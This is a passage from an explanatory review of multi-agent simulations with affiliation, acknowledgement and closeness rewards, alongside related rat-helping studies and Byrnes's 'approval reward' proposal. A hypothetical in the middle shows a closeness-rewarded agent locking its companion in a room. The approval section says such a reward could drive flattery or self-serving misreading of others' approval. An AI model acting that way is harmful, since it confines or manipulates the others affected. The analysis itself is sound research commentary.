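The reward also does not depend on how much the recipient benefits. Suppose a starving acquaintance with a score of 0 and a slightly hungry friend with a score of 0.75 both call for food. Giving to the acquaintance has a preliminary strength of 0.09, and giving to the friend has one of 0.135. The friend gets the food unless the acquaintance's call adds more urgency. An agent whose reward included the others' payoffs would be more likely to feed the one who needed it most.

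### Is it a cooperative reward under another name?

Volkmer and Alsabah do not base an agent's reward on a team score or another agent's payoff. An agent gains nothing when a group member finds food by itself, and it gains no more from saving a life than from providing a snack.

An agent with a full affiliation tank has little reason to give food, so helping depends on its need for company, which it weighs against hunger, pain and uncertainty. The list of rewards doesn't determine which two agents will spend time together or whether help will cross group lines. Such patterns can emerge from the way the agents' needs interact with their surroundings, even if the designers chose the reward for every act.

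The definition of the reward includes the helpful acts "give food" and "heal", and assigns each a positive amount of affiliation. Volkmer and Alsabah say an agent should respond to a request for food because helping produces affiliation signals. They conclude that the agents have "an intrinsic need to act altruistically". That conclusion follows only because the designers assigned those signals to helping.

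Eating fills an agent's energy tank because the agent has consumed food, an event in the simulated world. When an agent gives food away, the program adds to its affiliation tank only because the plan succeeded. It does not check whether the recipient is grateful or whether the two agents become closer as a result.

If the affiliation reward for giving food were zero and everything else stayed the same, the motive to feed a friend in the example would fall from 0.135 to 0.03, while the motive to exchange information would stay at 0.125. The agent would be just as lonely and would still seek out its friend, but it would have little reason to bring food.

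The agent also could not discover an indirect reason to feed a friend, such as strengthening the friendship to enjoy better company later. Friendly acts raise the social score, which increases future rewards, but the agent chooses by the immediate effects it expects on its needs and does not plan for a better relationship. Even if it did plan, exchanging information would raise the score by the same 0.1.

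A defender of the design could reply that affiliation is a need for friendly contact, and that giving food is one form of it. On this reading, the designers are rewarding contact in general, and the benefit to the recipient is a side effect. Giving food earns the same amount of affiliation as talking, which partly supports this reading.

On that reading, though, affiliation explains why the agent goes to its friend, but not why it gives food instead of talking. In the example, giving food leads by 0.01. That lead comes entirely from competence, because giving food earns 0.10 of competence and exchanging information earns 0.05.

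This lead is smaller than the 0.02 an agent requires before it changes plans, so an agent already talking to its friend would keep talking unless a call for food added enough urgency. A single failed delivery could also reverse the order of the two motives. Volkmer and Alsabah give new experiences a weight of about 0.3 when an agent revises its estimate of success. If the agent takes a simple weighted average, one failure lowers the estimate from 100% to 70%. With its needs unchanged, its motive to give food would then be about 0.101, compared with 0.113 for exchanging information.

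The design therefore includes a version of the substitution check, because agents can also gain affiliation by exchanging information, which is easier than giving food and doesn't use any up. Agents in the simulation chose to exchange information about places far more often than any other social plan, but that result alone does not show how many of them had food to give or had heard a request for it.

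The formula adds an urgency bonus separately from the agent's needs, so a call for healing could in principle lead an agent to help even if its affiliation tank was full. Such help would come from a rule about responding to calls. An ablation that removed the affiliation reward but kept the urgency bonus would show how much of the healing depends on each.

On balance, the rewards for giving food and healing are explicit cooperative rewards, although they apply to single acts and depend on the agent's need for affiliation. Because the designers had already listed helping among the ways to satisfy that need, the simulation cannot show that the need leads agents to discover helping. It can still provide evidence about whom the agents help, when, and what they prefer to do instead.

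### Who provides the reward

In Dörner's design, the reward for helping has to come from the recipient, as L-signals. Volkmer and Alsabah skip this step and have the program reward the helper directly.

Attaching the reward to the act removes several of the difficulties with L-signals. A recipient cannot accept food and withhold the helper's reward. An agent cannot satisfy its need for affiliation by following a good forager around, because the program rewards only those who take part in a social act. The helper also receives its reward as soon as the plan succeeds, so it can easily connect the two. Under Dörner's rules, an attacker could avoid signs of rejection by eliminating its victim, whereas here the program deducts affiliation for the attack itself, whatever the victim does.

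The drawback of rewarding only listed acts is that the agents have less to discover. Dörner and colleagues allow for help of any kind, so one agent could earn L-signals by leading a thirsty agent to water, even if nobody had programmed a plan for doing so. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents can earn affiliation only from the acts on their list. If the designers added thirst to the simulation but no plan for giving water, a lonely agent would have no social reason to help a thirsty one.

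Dörner's rule also makes the reward depend on a real improvement in the recipient's condition, since food that satisfies no need produces no L-signals. The recipient's welfare therefore matters indirectly, which makes his design more like payoff mixing in this respect.

Volkmer and Alsabah suggest that later versions could use reinforcement learning, with changes in the need tanks as the reward. Agents could then learn their own sequences of actions instead of choosing from finished plans, and might look further ahead. If the designers kept the same list of rewards, however, the agents would be learning how to give food in a program that already rewarded them for giving it. Rewarding only the recipient's response, or contact of any kind, would be more informative, because the agents would have to learn whether giving food was a good way to get that reward.

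## What agents with an affiliation need did in simulation

Volkmer and Alsabah ran three versions of their simulation. The first has a single group of ten agents. The second has two groups that start as bitter enemies, with social scores of about −0.9 between them, and the third has two groups that start as moderate enemies, at about −0.5. They generated three pairs of teams whose members differ slightly in their needs, and ran each version nine times, using three random seeds per pair. They mapped who liked whom at step 5,000.

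The researchers expected a single group to fight internally and split. They thought a hostile second group would shift the fighting to outsiders and stabilise relations inside each group, while milder hostility would allow a few friendships between the groups. Most of these predictions came true, but helping made up only a small part of what the agents did.

### Talking instead of helping

Agents healed injured companions, and an agent with food could bring some to a hungry one that called for it. But they exchanged information about places far more often than they interacted in any other way. In one run that Volkmer and Alsabah present as an example, agents chose to exchange information most of the time and rarely chose any other social plan.

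Talking earns the same basic amount of affiliation as giving food or healing, but it requires less. An agent can talk to any willing agent nearby, whereas it can give food only if it has some in storage and another agent wants it, and it can heal only injured agents.

The agents' usual routine left even fewer occasions for giving. A hungry agent went to a place where it had found food before. After eating, it looked for a friend and the two exchanged information, usually near the food. When one of them got hungry again, it went to the nearest food and its friend followed, and then they went back to exchanging information. Agents called for food only as a last resort, so two agents living beside a food source seldom needed to.

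Friendship did not keep the two agents together through a shortage. They separated when the food nearby ran out, which is when sharing would have mattered most. Volkmer and Alsabah don't report whether either agent still had food in storage, so the separations may not have been refusals to share.

Information about places could count as help if it led a hungry agent to food. But the listener gives this information a weight of only 10% if it already knows the place. Two agents that travel together will know many of the same places, and they get the same affiliation reward for telling each other about those places as for passing on something new and useful.

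Volkmer and Alsabah could not explain why the agents preferred talking about places to gossiping about other agents, since both earn the same reward. The tie may explain the preference, because the program has to choose between equally attractive plans by some arbitrary rule, such as the order in which it lists them, and may then make the same choice every time.

The amount of talking is also hard to explain from the reward table alone. Volkmer and Alsabah describe exchanging information as the best way to satisfy affiliation, certainty and competence together. But if an agent lacks 0.2 of each, talking to the best possible friend has a preliminary strength of 0.10, compared with 0.11 for exploring. Talking is stronger only if the agent's shortage of affiliation is larger than its other shortages. And a single exchange with that friend makes up for 80 steps of leakage from the affiliation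 tank.

Something else probably kept the pairs talking too, possibly a rule about answering calls. Agents can call for information as well as for food or healing, and calls for information may make talking more urgent, just as calls for healing make healing more urgent. If so, some of the agents' sociability came from this rule rather than from their need for company.

### Attacking first and healing afterwards

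In the single-group runs, some agents began by exploring the map and others by attacking members of their own group. The explorers were short of both certainty and competence. The attackers were short only of competence, and in that state the formula favours attacking even a friend.

A very small shortage of certainty prevents such an attack. Attacking a friend reduces certainty and exploring increases it, so an agent that lacks 0.2 of competence prefers exploring to attacking once it also lacks about 0.045 of certainty. The certainty tank leaks that much in nine steps. Whether agents began peacefully or violently could therefore depend on slight differences in how full their tanks were, even though they all liked one another about equally.

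Volkmer and Alsabah write that the agents quickly realised that violence backfires, because it costs them affiliation and the victims may fight back. The formula would produce the same change in behaviour in an agent that learned nothing. After attacking a friend, the agent in this example has a full competence tank and lacks about 0.44 of affiliation. The preliminary strength is now −0.21 for attacking another friend and 0.15 for healing the victim.

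Healing gives extra competence, but this makes no difference to an agent whose competence tank is full, so talking to the victim would also have a strength of 0.15. The victim's call for healing may have decided the choice, because it adds urgency.

An average hit appears to remove about 6.5 points of health, and an average treatment appears to restore about 10. (The appendix seems to swap the averages and spreads for these settings, as it does for the leak rates.) A single treatment can undo a typical hit, but the attacker keeps the competence it gained. The reward table also includes a plan for self-healing, so some victims might have recovered without help. An injured agent gains 0.20 of affiliation when a companion heals it, so it has a reason to ask for treatment even when it could treat itself.

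The versions with two groups began the same way. In the single group, attacks became rare after the early part of a run. Leakage may have contributed to this, because after an agent's tanks have been leaking for a while, competence is rarely the only one that is low.

### Best friends and the agent left out

By step 5,000, the single group had broken up into pairs, with only weak links between them. The social scores encourage pairing because three exchanges with a friend raise that friend's score from 0.75 to the maximum of 1, which raises the affiliation from each further exchange from 0.35 to 0.40.

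Meanwhile, the agent's opinions of everyone else fade. If it meets a group member at the start of a run and never interacts with it again, its score for that member falls from 0.75 to about 0.45 after 1,000 steps and 0.06 after 5,000. Talking to that member would then earn about 0.21, roughly half of what talking to the best friend would earn. The agent therefore has a growing reason to return to the same friend, whether or not that friend has ever helped it.

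These closed pairs could lead to violence. In an example from Volkmer and Alsabah, two agents are talking when a third, short of affiliation, tries to join them. They reject it, and it loses certainty and competence. After enough rejections, its competence falls below a tipping point and it may attack in revenge. Volkmer and Alsabah interpret this as a mixture of frustration and envy. It resembles the jealousy Detje predicted. However, these agents do not plan ahead, so the third agent could not be attacking one of the pair to win back the other's company.

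The published numbers only partly explain the revenge. A failed exchange of information lowers competence by 0.20 and certainty by 0.15, but it also lowers affiliation by 0.20, which gives the agent a reason not to attack. If the third agent starts with full tanks and feels neutral about the pair, one rejection gives attacking a preliminary strength of 0.02 and exploring one of 0.095. A second rejection doubles both figures, so exploring remains the better choice.

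Attacking would be the better option in this example only if the third agent already disliked its target strongly, with a score of about −0.8 or lower. One attack lowers a score by only 0.1, so it would take repeated fights or hostile gossip for a group member to become that disliked. Urgency could also have contributed. Volkmer and Alsabah do not report how often revenge occurred, so it is difficult to tell whether rejection caused it or merely came before it.

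A need for acceptance can also lead agents to join in excluding another player. In a ball game described in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), eight of ten language-model agents ended up passing the ball to the players who were excluding someone, and their stated reasons included wanting to be accepted.

### Adding an enemy group

The agents fought more overall when a highly hostile second group was on the map. They still attacked members of their own group early on, but after the groups met, they mostly attacked the other group. The affiliation penalty for attacking a highly hostile agent is so small that the need for affiliation gave agents almost no reason to hold back. The typical attacker was alone and low on certainty and competence when it met a member of the other group.

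Even so, the two groups lived together peacefully most of the time, which Volkmer and Alsabah had not expected. They show a scene at step 1,000 in which two pairs from one team and one pair from the other are talking and taking food breaks without interfering with one another. Only a handful of agents fought.

Talking and eating kept the pairs occupied, and the motive to attack may also have been weaker than the designers thought. In the earlier worked example, attacking a bitter enemy scores only 0.004 higher than exploring, too little to make an agent that is already exploring change plans. Because enmity fades without contact, that difference would disappear about 20 steps after a first meeting.

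By step 5,000, the scores between the groups had drifted towards zero, which Volkmer and Alsabah suggest might allow the groups to merge. But the program makes scores fade over time, so they can approach zero without the agents making peace. With no further contact, an agent's score for an enemy goes from −0.9 to about −0.02 by the end of the run, close to the 0.06 for a group member whom the agent has not dealt with either.

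Members of each group also became closer to one another. The average score between them was higher than in the single-group version, and more of the strong friendships lasted. Volkmer and Alsabah explain that the second group forced agents to move around more to find food and avoid enemies. This broke up the pairs and brought agents into contact with more of their own group.

In their abstract, they attribute the increase in cohesion to "an out-group bias". But adding a second group also doubled the number of agents looking for food. If the food supply stayed the same, competition for food alone could have broken up some of the pairs. Cohesion also rose in the moderately hostile version, which fits that explanation. A run with twenty agents in a single friendly group would have helped separate the effects of hostility and crowding. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*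 (2025) uses a causal analysis of language-model agents and identifies the perception of realistic threats as a driver of conflict between groups.

### Friendships between enemies

In four of the nine highly hostile runs, agents from opposite groups began to interact socially. In one of these runs, the agent Denica formed a strong friendship with Marlayna, from the other group. Both had a close to average need for company, with affiliation tanks that leaked by about 0.0047 and 0.0051 per step, compared with an average of 0.005.

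Volkmer and Alsabah attribute these friendships to the agents' circumstances. When a lone agent short of affiliation meets a member of the enemy group, it talks to that agent because it can see nobody else. Each exchange improves their relationship and makes the next one more rewarding, and the two may eventually settle into the usual routine of talking and eating together.

This happens only if the agent's other needs are fairly well satisfied. If it is even shorter of certainty and competence than of affiliation, it attacks the enemy or leaves to explore. The reward table shows how narrow the opening is. Suppose the agent's affiliation tank is completely empty and it lacks equal amounts of certainty and competence. Leaving out urgency, and assuming every plan is certain to succeed, it prefers talking as long as those two shortages stay below these limits:

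| Agent it meets | Limit for preferring talking to attacking | Limit for preferring talking to exploring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend (*s* = 0.75) | No limit | 0.62 |
| Moderate enemy (*s* = −0.5) | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Bitter enemy (*s* = −0.9) | 0.07 | 0.04 |

At the usual leakage rate, a completely lonely agent would talk to a bitter enemy only within about seven steps of having both tanks full, and to a moderate enemy only within about 36.

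The first exchange with a moderate enemy also earns more affiliation, 0.10 compared with 0.02 from a bitter enemy. Raising a score of −0.5 to neutral takes five friendly acts. Raising a score of −0.9 takes nine, and an agent can lose interest or find one of its own friends before then.

The results of the moderately hostile version fit this calculation. Agents fought less and interacted across the group line much more, and they started doing so earlier. Friendships between the groups apparently developed in all nine runs. (Volkmer and Alsabah write that there was no run without "intra-group" relations, but their next sentence is about agents from opposing groups.)

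This fits the worked example, where an agent would rather attack a bitter enemy than feed it, but would rather feed a moderate enemy than attack it. The two versions have the same needs, rewards and list of plans, and differ only in the starting score between the groups. The difference in how the groups got on therefore comes from that score and the rules that use it. Affiliation gives lonely agents a reason to approach an enemy, but the starting score largely determines whether they act on it.

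Because the designers set that score by hand, the simulation cannot show whether agents would come to favour their own group without it. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether simple group boundaries are enough to make language-model agents favour their own group.

### How strong the evidence is

Volkmer and Alsabah report "altruism toward in-group agents and adversarial tendencies toward out-group agents" in their abstract. Their results support the claim about adversarial tendencies better than the claim about altruism. Agents attacked the other group more than their own after the two groups met, at least under high hostility. But the friendly behaviour within groups was mostly talking. They count this as social interaction, along with healing and giving food, so a higher count of interactions doesn't mean that agents helped each other more.

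The simulation provides little evidence either way on whether helping left agents worse off, because Volkmer and Alsabah do not report how hungry the agents that gave food were or whether they went short of food later. They also do not compare how often agents answered calls from their own group and from the other group, which would measure favouritism in helping better than the total number of social acts.

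The design fails the definition check regardless of the results, because the reward explicitly includes giving food and healing. Even this reward was a weak incentive to give, since agents seldom did so when they could get the same affiliation by talking.

The substitution check requires a version of the simulation without the affiliation reward, which Volkmer and Alsabah did not run. All three of their versions keep the reward and vary the number of groups and their hostility, so it is hard to know how much of the healing depended on affiliation and how much on urgency or competence. The agents' preference for talking does not clearly isolate the effect of affiliation either, because they had fewer opportunities to give food.

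Agents can evidently organise themselves without a need for acceptance, so the formation of groups doesn't establish the role of affiliation either. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) gave agents a different intrinsic reward, empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent has over what it will experience next. Characteristic forms of group organisation appeared in a pair of agents joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock.

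The number of runs is another limitation. The nine runs per version come from only three sets of teams, whose members have very similar needs, so they cover a narrow range of possible societies. Volkmer and Alsabah include counts for every run in their appendix but rely mainly on individual examples. They call some differences significant without reporting a statistical test.

The designers hard-coded every action plan, so only the timing of these plans and the resulting relationships emerged. The pairs, the early violence and the friendships between enemies count as emergent because no single line of the reward table specifies them.

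### Proposed changes and later work

Volkmer and Alsabah propose adjusting the rewards and leak rates, and expanding the social plans so that agents spend less time with their best friends. For example, reducing the affiliation earned from repeated contact with the same partner would give agents a reason to visit others, and fewer might face rejection by a closed pair. But agents could still meet all their social needs by talking. To make helping more common, the designers would have to make talking less rewarding than helping, which would strengthen the explicit reward for help.

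The proposed switch to reinforcement learning could reduce the early violence. In the earlier example, attacking a friend and then healing it raises competence by 0.45 overall but lowers affiliation by about 0.11 and certainty by 0.10. Two rounds of exploring raise competence by 0.50 and certainty by 0.60 without lowering affiliation. If exploring doesn't take much longer, an agent that looks two actions ahead should prefer it.

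Learning would not necessarily make the agents more helpful, because a learner with the same rewards might find an even more efficient way to meet its affiliation need by talking. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) gives some further reason for doubt. It reports that agents trained to look after their own bodily needs helped each other only when one agent's distress directly affected the other's well-being. Those agents were rewarded for meeting bodily needs, not for gaining acceptance, so the result does not rule out that an affiliation reward could work.

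Two further suggestions are to study how differences in personality affect relations within and between groups, and to compare the agents' behaviour with that of people and animals. The existing teams are too similar for the first study, because most of their affiliation tanks leak between 0.0045 and 0.0055 per step. A useful study would have to include some agents with a much greater need for company than others.

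As of December 2026, the simulation appears to have no published replication or direct follow-up. Volkmer and Alsabah made the program available for download, so it should be fairly easy to add the missing control runs, such as one in which agents still earn affiliation by talking but not by giving food or healing.

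## Learning agents rewarded for acknowledgement or closeness

Volkmer and Alsabah's agents could give food from their first step because the designers had given them "give food" as a ready-made plan. An agent that learns by trial and error usually starts with much smaller actions, such as moving one square or eating whatever is there, and has to discover by chance how to help. Because the other agents are also learning, an act that brought a friendly response early in training may not bring one later.

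Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, found that Q-learning agents mostly refused to help one another, even though helping could earn them a good reputation. In their game, ten agents meet in random pairs, and each can give up 1 point so that its partner gains a larger benefit. An agent earns a good public reputation by helping partners in good standing and refusing those in bad standing. An evolutionary model, in which agents copy successful strategies from a fixed list, predicts up to 70% cooperation under this rule when the benefit is 5 points. The Q-learning agents cooperated only about 40% of the time, even with a benefit of 10 points.

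Universal refusal is also stable in this game, and early in training, when all the agents act erratically, a partner's reputation is a poor guide to what it will do. The evolutionary agents have another advantage besides the list, since they can copy successful neighbours, while a learner has only its own experience. A good reputation is a kind of acceptance, but it brings no reward by itself here. With an affiliation reward, learners would be rewarded for acceptance immediately, which might get them past this early stage.

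### Letting the other one eat

Sequeira, Melo and colleagues (2011), in *Emerging Social Awareness*, gave two learning agents a social reward modelled on PSI theory. The agents live on a small map and have five actions: a move in each of four directions, and "eat". An agent is full for one step after a meal and gets hungry if it goes 30 steps without another. It knows whether it was the last to eat, and it notices the other agent only when they are in the same place. Its reward has three parts:

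reward = *a* × food signal + *b* × external social signal + *c* × internal social signal

The food signal is 1 when the agent is full, −0.15 when it is hungry and 0 otherwise. Only the agent that ate last receives the social signals, and only while it is at a food source. The external signal is +1 if that agent holds back while the other eats there, and −1 if it tries to eat too. The internal signal is +1 for holding back and −1 for eating, whether or not the other agent is present. Sequeira and colleagues interpret the external signal as acceptance by the other agent, and the internal signal as the satisfaction of meeting one's own standards, like the internal L-signals in Bach's theory.

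They chose the weights *a*, *b* and *c* by searching through combinations of values between 0 and 1 for the one that gave the two agents the highest combined total of food signals. They call this total the population's fitness.

They tested the reward in three scenarios. In the single-food scenario, the program moves the agents after every meal so that the one that just ate starts closer to the food. If both try to eat at once, neither succeeds. The equal-resource scenario adds a second food source. The stronger-agent scenario has one food source and both agents start from the same place, but when both try to eat, the stronger one always gets the food.

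| Scenario | Fitness with food reward only | Fitness with social reward | Weights (food, external, internal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single food | −4,029.9 | 2,355.8 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Equal resources | 13,629.1 | 13,969.9 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 |
| Stronger agent | 441.7 | 8,019.2 | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 |

These are averages over 100 runs of 100,000 steps. In the ablation runs, agents receive only the food reward. Where food is scarce, they do much worse as a pair than agents that also receive the social reward, typically because one of them starves. Where there is enough food for both, the social reward adds only 2.5%.

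The weights also explain why the stronger agent shares. If it ate last and the weaker agent is now trying to eat, holding back earns it 0.57 + 0.29 = 0.86, while a meal earns it 0.14 after weighting. Holding back therefore earns about six times as much as eating, so the agent doesn't need much of a social nature to do it.

When the last eater is alone at the food, the single-food weights give it 0.33 for a meal and take away 0.33 through the internal signal, for a total of zero. Waiting earns it 0.33 on every step, or about 0.28 once it is hungry. Taken literally, the formula would make an agent stand over the food and starve if its companion never came. In the experiment, the wait ended when the companion came and ate.

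### What the sharers gave up

Sequeira and colleagues say in their abstract that the agents trade individual welfare for social acknowledgement, and in their conclusion that the effect on each individual's fitness is small. They give only combined totals for the two agents, but separate figures can be roughly estimated from these.

An agent that is hungry for an entire run scores about −15,000. The selfish pair in the stronger-agent scenario scored 441.7 together, so the stronger agent could have scored at most about 15,400. The socially rewarded pair scored 8,019.2 together, or roughly 4,000 each if they ate equally often. The stronger agent would then have given up as much as 11,000 points of its own fitness.

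The single-food scenario is different because neither agent knows which of them would end up with all the food. Selfish pairs average about −2,000 per agent and sharing pairs about +1,200, so an agent that could end up in either position does better on average if both share. The agent that would have got all the food still loses a lot by sharing. The design therefore probably passes the cost check, most convincingly for the stronger agent, but confirming this would require figures for each agent.

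### Who supplies the acknowledgement

The program works out the "acknowledgement" from who ate last and who is eating now. The other agent sends nothing, so it can't withhold the acknowledgement, fake it or give it for some other favour. The program applies a turn-taking rule, under which whoever ate last should let the other eat. That rule fails the definition check about as plainly as Volkmer and Alsabah's reward for giving food.

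The agents had no ready-made plan for sharing, so they had to find the food, reach it and discover that holding back there brought a reward. But they learned how to collect a reward for sharing, not that sharing is a way to be accepted. The group's welfare also entered the design through the search for weights, which used the pair's combined fitness, although neither agent ever received it as a reward. Sequeira and colleagues describe the signal as one possible interpretation for a very simple scenario, and say they were not trying to build a detailed signalling mechanism.

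More recent learning experiments also reward cooperation directly. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), agents acting for human users receive an "intrinsic" bonus only when both parties cooperate. With the bonus, they settle more often on the outcome that is best for everyone. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) comes closer to a social motive, because an agent's intrinsic reward depends on the gap between its own contribution to the public good and the group's average. But the reward still depends on contribution, so an agent couldn't gain reputation in some other way, such as by being entertaining.

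A stricter experiment would let the companion decide when to acknowledge the other agent. The companion would then have to learn whom to acknowledge while its partner learned what acknowledgement was worth. Anastassacos and colleagues identify this as a coordination problem separate from learning to respond to reputations. To get their learners to cooperate, they added some agents with fixed behaviour and a reward for how well an agent's strategy would do against a copy of itself. That reward also favours helping, because two helpers do better than two refusers.

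### Staying near a caregiver

A reward for closeness is much easier to define without reference to help, since the program only has to measure distance. The nearest thing to a direct test is *Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?* (Zhou, Cross and colleagues, 2024), which simulated infants moving along a line near a caregiver. One group received an intrinsic reward for staying close, while the other received only external rewards from the caregiver and the surroundings.

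The infants without the closeness reward still developed behaviour that resembled attachment. Adding the reward made some overall behaviour more realistic but distorted the patterns within subgroups. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that staying close to another agent is not enough to show that an agent needs company.

The follow-up paper, *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, 2025), shows how this can happen. Its model puts the caregiver at one end of a row of ten cells. The infant gets more reward for exploring further away, but it also runs into more hazards there, which make it distressed. The penalty for distress grows the longer it lasts. Distress ends when the infant calms itself or returns to the caregiver's cell and receives comfort, but the infant gets no reward for closeness itself.

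Infants that seldom calmed down by themselves learned different habits with different caregivers. Those whose caregiver always comforted them explored and came back when distressed. Those whose caregiver comforted them on only 10% of steps and otherwise ignored them had to spend longer at its side. Those whose caregiver punished them kept away from it even when distressed and took few risks. Infants that calmed down easily stayed far from every type of caregiver.

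Some infants hardly left the caregiver, which an observer would call clinging. These infants had the inconsistent caregiver, rarely calmed down alone and were especially sensitive to distress, so exploring wasn't worth the risk. Their clinging came from unreliable comfort and fear of hazards. Changing the weight of social rewards had no clear effect on how far infants in general strayed.

Neither model tests helping. In the 2025 model, the caregiver follows a fixed rule, and the infant can't do anything for the caregiver. The infant has a small incentive to become distressed, because comfort earns a reward only when the infant is distressed. With equal weights, one act of comfort earns 0.5, twice as much as a step at the far end of the row, and the first few steps of distress barely reduce the reward.

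### A companion behind a door

To see how a reward for closeness alone would affect another agent, suppose a simulated agent's companion is locked in the next room. The agent earns 1 point per step when they are in the same room, 0.3 when only the door is between them, and nothing when the companion is further away. It loses 2 points each time it opens or closes the door. It looks 20 steps ahead.

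If the agent leaves the door shut, it earns 20 × 0.3 = 6 points. If it opens the door and the companion comes in and stays, it earns 20 − 2 = 18, so it opens the door. But if the companion would leave for good, opening earns −2, so the agent keeps the door shut. If the companion would spend a fraction *p* of its time in the room and the rest far away, opening earns 20*p* − 2, so the agent lets the companion out only if *p* is above 0.4.

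If the companion is already in the agent's room and free to come and go, the agent earns 20*p* for leaving the door open and 18 for closing it with both of them inside. It therefore does better to close the door whenever *p* is below 0.9. With a companion that likes its company 60% of the time, the same agent would free the companion from the next room but would lock it in if they were already together.

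The reward calculation doesn't include the companion's hunger or fear. The agent helps when doing so brings the two together, but otherwise the same reward leads it to confine its companion. A learning agent doesn't need to plan either behavior. If it accidentally shuts the door once and then collects more reward than usual, its estimate of the value of shutting the door goes up.

Clinging is a milder version of the same failure. An agent that follows its companion everywhere may get in the way at a food source or keep the companion from others it would rather be with. A reward based only on distance gives the agent no reason to back off.

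A designer could reward only contact that the companion starts while it is free to leave. The agent would then have a reason to be good company, perhaps by bringing food, which would be fairly interesting evidence of help emerging from a social need. But it would also have a reason to become the companion's only source of food. Rewarding acknowledgement might also discourage imprisonment if the companion can refuse to give it, but not if the program computes it from events.

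### The same question about rats

Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about whether rats behave like this agent. In 2011, a team at the University of Chicago put a free rat in an arena with its cagemate locked in a plastic tube, which the free rat could open by tipping over the door. After 12 days of sessions, 23 of 30 rats had become openers, compared with 5 of 40 in control groups whose tubes were empty or held a toy rat.

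To test a case in which the companion leaves, the team used nine rats that had already learned to open the tube, but opening it now released the cagemate into a separate compartment. The rats kept opening the tube when it held a cagemate and stopped when it was empty. In another test, rats faced one tube with a cagemate and one with five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally fast and ate 3.5 chips on average, leaving the rest for the other rat. The team concluded that the rats were acting to end distress, either the cagemate's or their own.

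Critics objected to the order of the tests. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* explains that the rats had first opened the door when doing so brought contact, and the habit may have carried over. In 2014, a group that included researchers at American University started with untrained rats, which did not learn to release a partner into a more distant space. Rats with experience of the door kept touching it even when this freed nobody, and trapped rats often went back into the tube after release.

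In *Does a rat free a trapped rat due to empathy* (2018), each of six rats chose between two end boxes in a maze. The rats preferred releasing a trapped rat to entering an empty box, but showed no preference when the alternative was a rat whose tube wasn't locked. Heslin and Brown (2021) likewise found no preference for helping when rats could have social interaction without helping.

The empathy explanation also requires the trapped rat to be distressed, and Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, doubt that it is. After four sessions locked in a tube, rats spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. Rats and hamsters live in burrows, so a tube may attract them, though choosing to enter an open tube is not quite the same as tolerating a locked one. The researchers also point to an earlier experiment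 with a cylinder so tight that the trapped rats struggled visibly. The free rats stayed away from the cylinder and didn't help.

Some evidence for the other side is hard to explain by contact alone. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats given an anti-anxiety drug opened a tube for chocolate but not for a trapped cagemate, which suggests that rats normally free a cagemate because its distress upsets them. The drug could also have made them less interested in company, so this isn't decisive. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports that rats also adjust gifts of food to their partner's need.

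In a different setup, rats opened a door for a soaked rat in a pool but not for a rat in the same pool without water. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues (2017) replied with experiments in which company and proximity to the water maintained the preference for releasing a wet rat.

Rats may well have several motives for freeing a trapped companion. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, found that trained rats opened the tube more often and faster when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that had practised freeing a trapped partner kept opening the box when it was empty. Contact and habit seem able to explain most of the tube results, though not obviously the food sharing. Designers of simulated agents should therefore test the case in which the companion leaves,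 using agents that have never earned contact by opening a door. This takes weeks with rats, but with programs it only requires a copy of the untrained agent.

### Wanting to be approved of

An agent can be close to another agent that strongly dislikes it, so a designer might prefer to reward it for how the other agent feels about it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 2*, proposes that human brains contain something like this, which he calls approval reward. A person feels pleasure when friends or people they admire seem to feel good about that person or their actions, and displeasure when those people seem to disapprove. Byrnes separates this from sympathy reward, which responds to how the other person is doing. His theory is about human motives and is not based on a simulation, and he says the brain circuit he proposes is hypothetical.

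On this account, people help partly because they want credit and want to avoid blame. They also follow the norms of those they admire, whatever those norms are. Imagining a friend's reaction gives a weak version of the same reward, even when nobody is watching. Byrnes suspects that people do this thousands of times a day and that we call the result pride. The imagined reaction would give someone at least a slight reason to behave well when nobody will ever find out, because the situation resembles others in which they were caught. *Value Internalization* (2024) explores a related idea in which a learning agent builds a model of its caregiver's social reward, so that it can keep up the rewarded behaviour after the caregiver stops rewarding it.

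The same motive has many bad effects. People who want credit may compete for it, hide problems, lie or flatter. Powerful people can choose their company, and approval reward makes them prefer those who praise them. Their subordinates are also unusually motivated to please them. Someone who faces disapproval can change their behavior, but they can also avoid the critic, decide that the critic is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that the critic approves.

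An artificial agent can't observe another's feelings and has to estimate them, so a reward for being liked can come from a wrong estimate. Byrnes gives the example of a child who begs an adult to watch him win a video game. The adult says twice that he doesn't care, and the child beams and thanks him anyway. The child's reward depends on his mistaken belief about the adult. An artificial agent that can raise its reward by overestimating how much others like it has no need to help them.

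Another reader of the essay argued that approval reward can't explain how people began punishing those who break norms, since at the start nobody would have approved. It can explain why they continue once punishing is a known way to show good values. Byrnes replied that punishment could first arise from ordinary conflicts of interest, and that people could then learn what it signals. Helping could probably start in a similar way, with the first approval coming from hungry agents that are pleased to get food.

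Byrnes is interested in whether a reward like this could make a future human-level AI safer. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he writes that he has "strong concerns" that it won't work but has no proof that it can't.

In the closed-door case, an agent with approval reward would do better than one rewarded only for closeness. It might free a trapped companion that was about to leave for good, because the companion would be glad to get out. But if the agents it admired wanted the door kept shut, it would have a reason to keep it shut. It could also stop going near the door if the companion's complaints became unpleasant enough.

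## Rewards tied to another agent's condition

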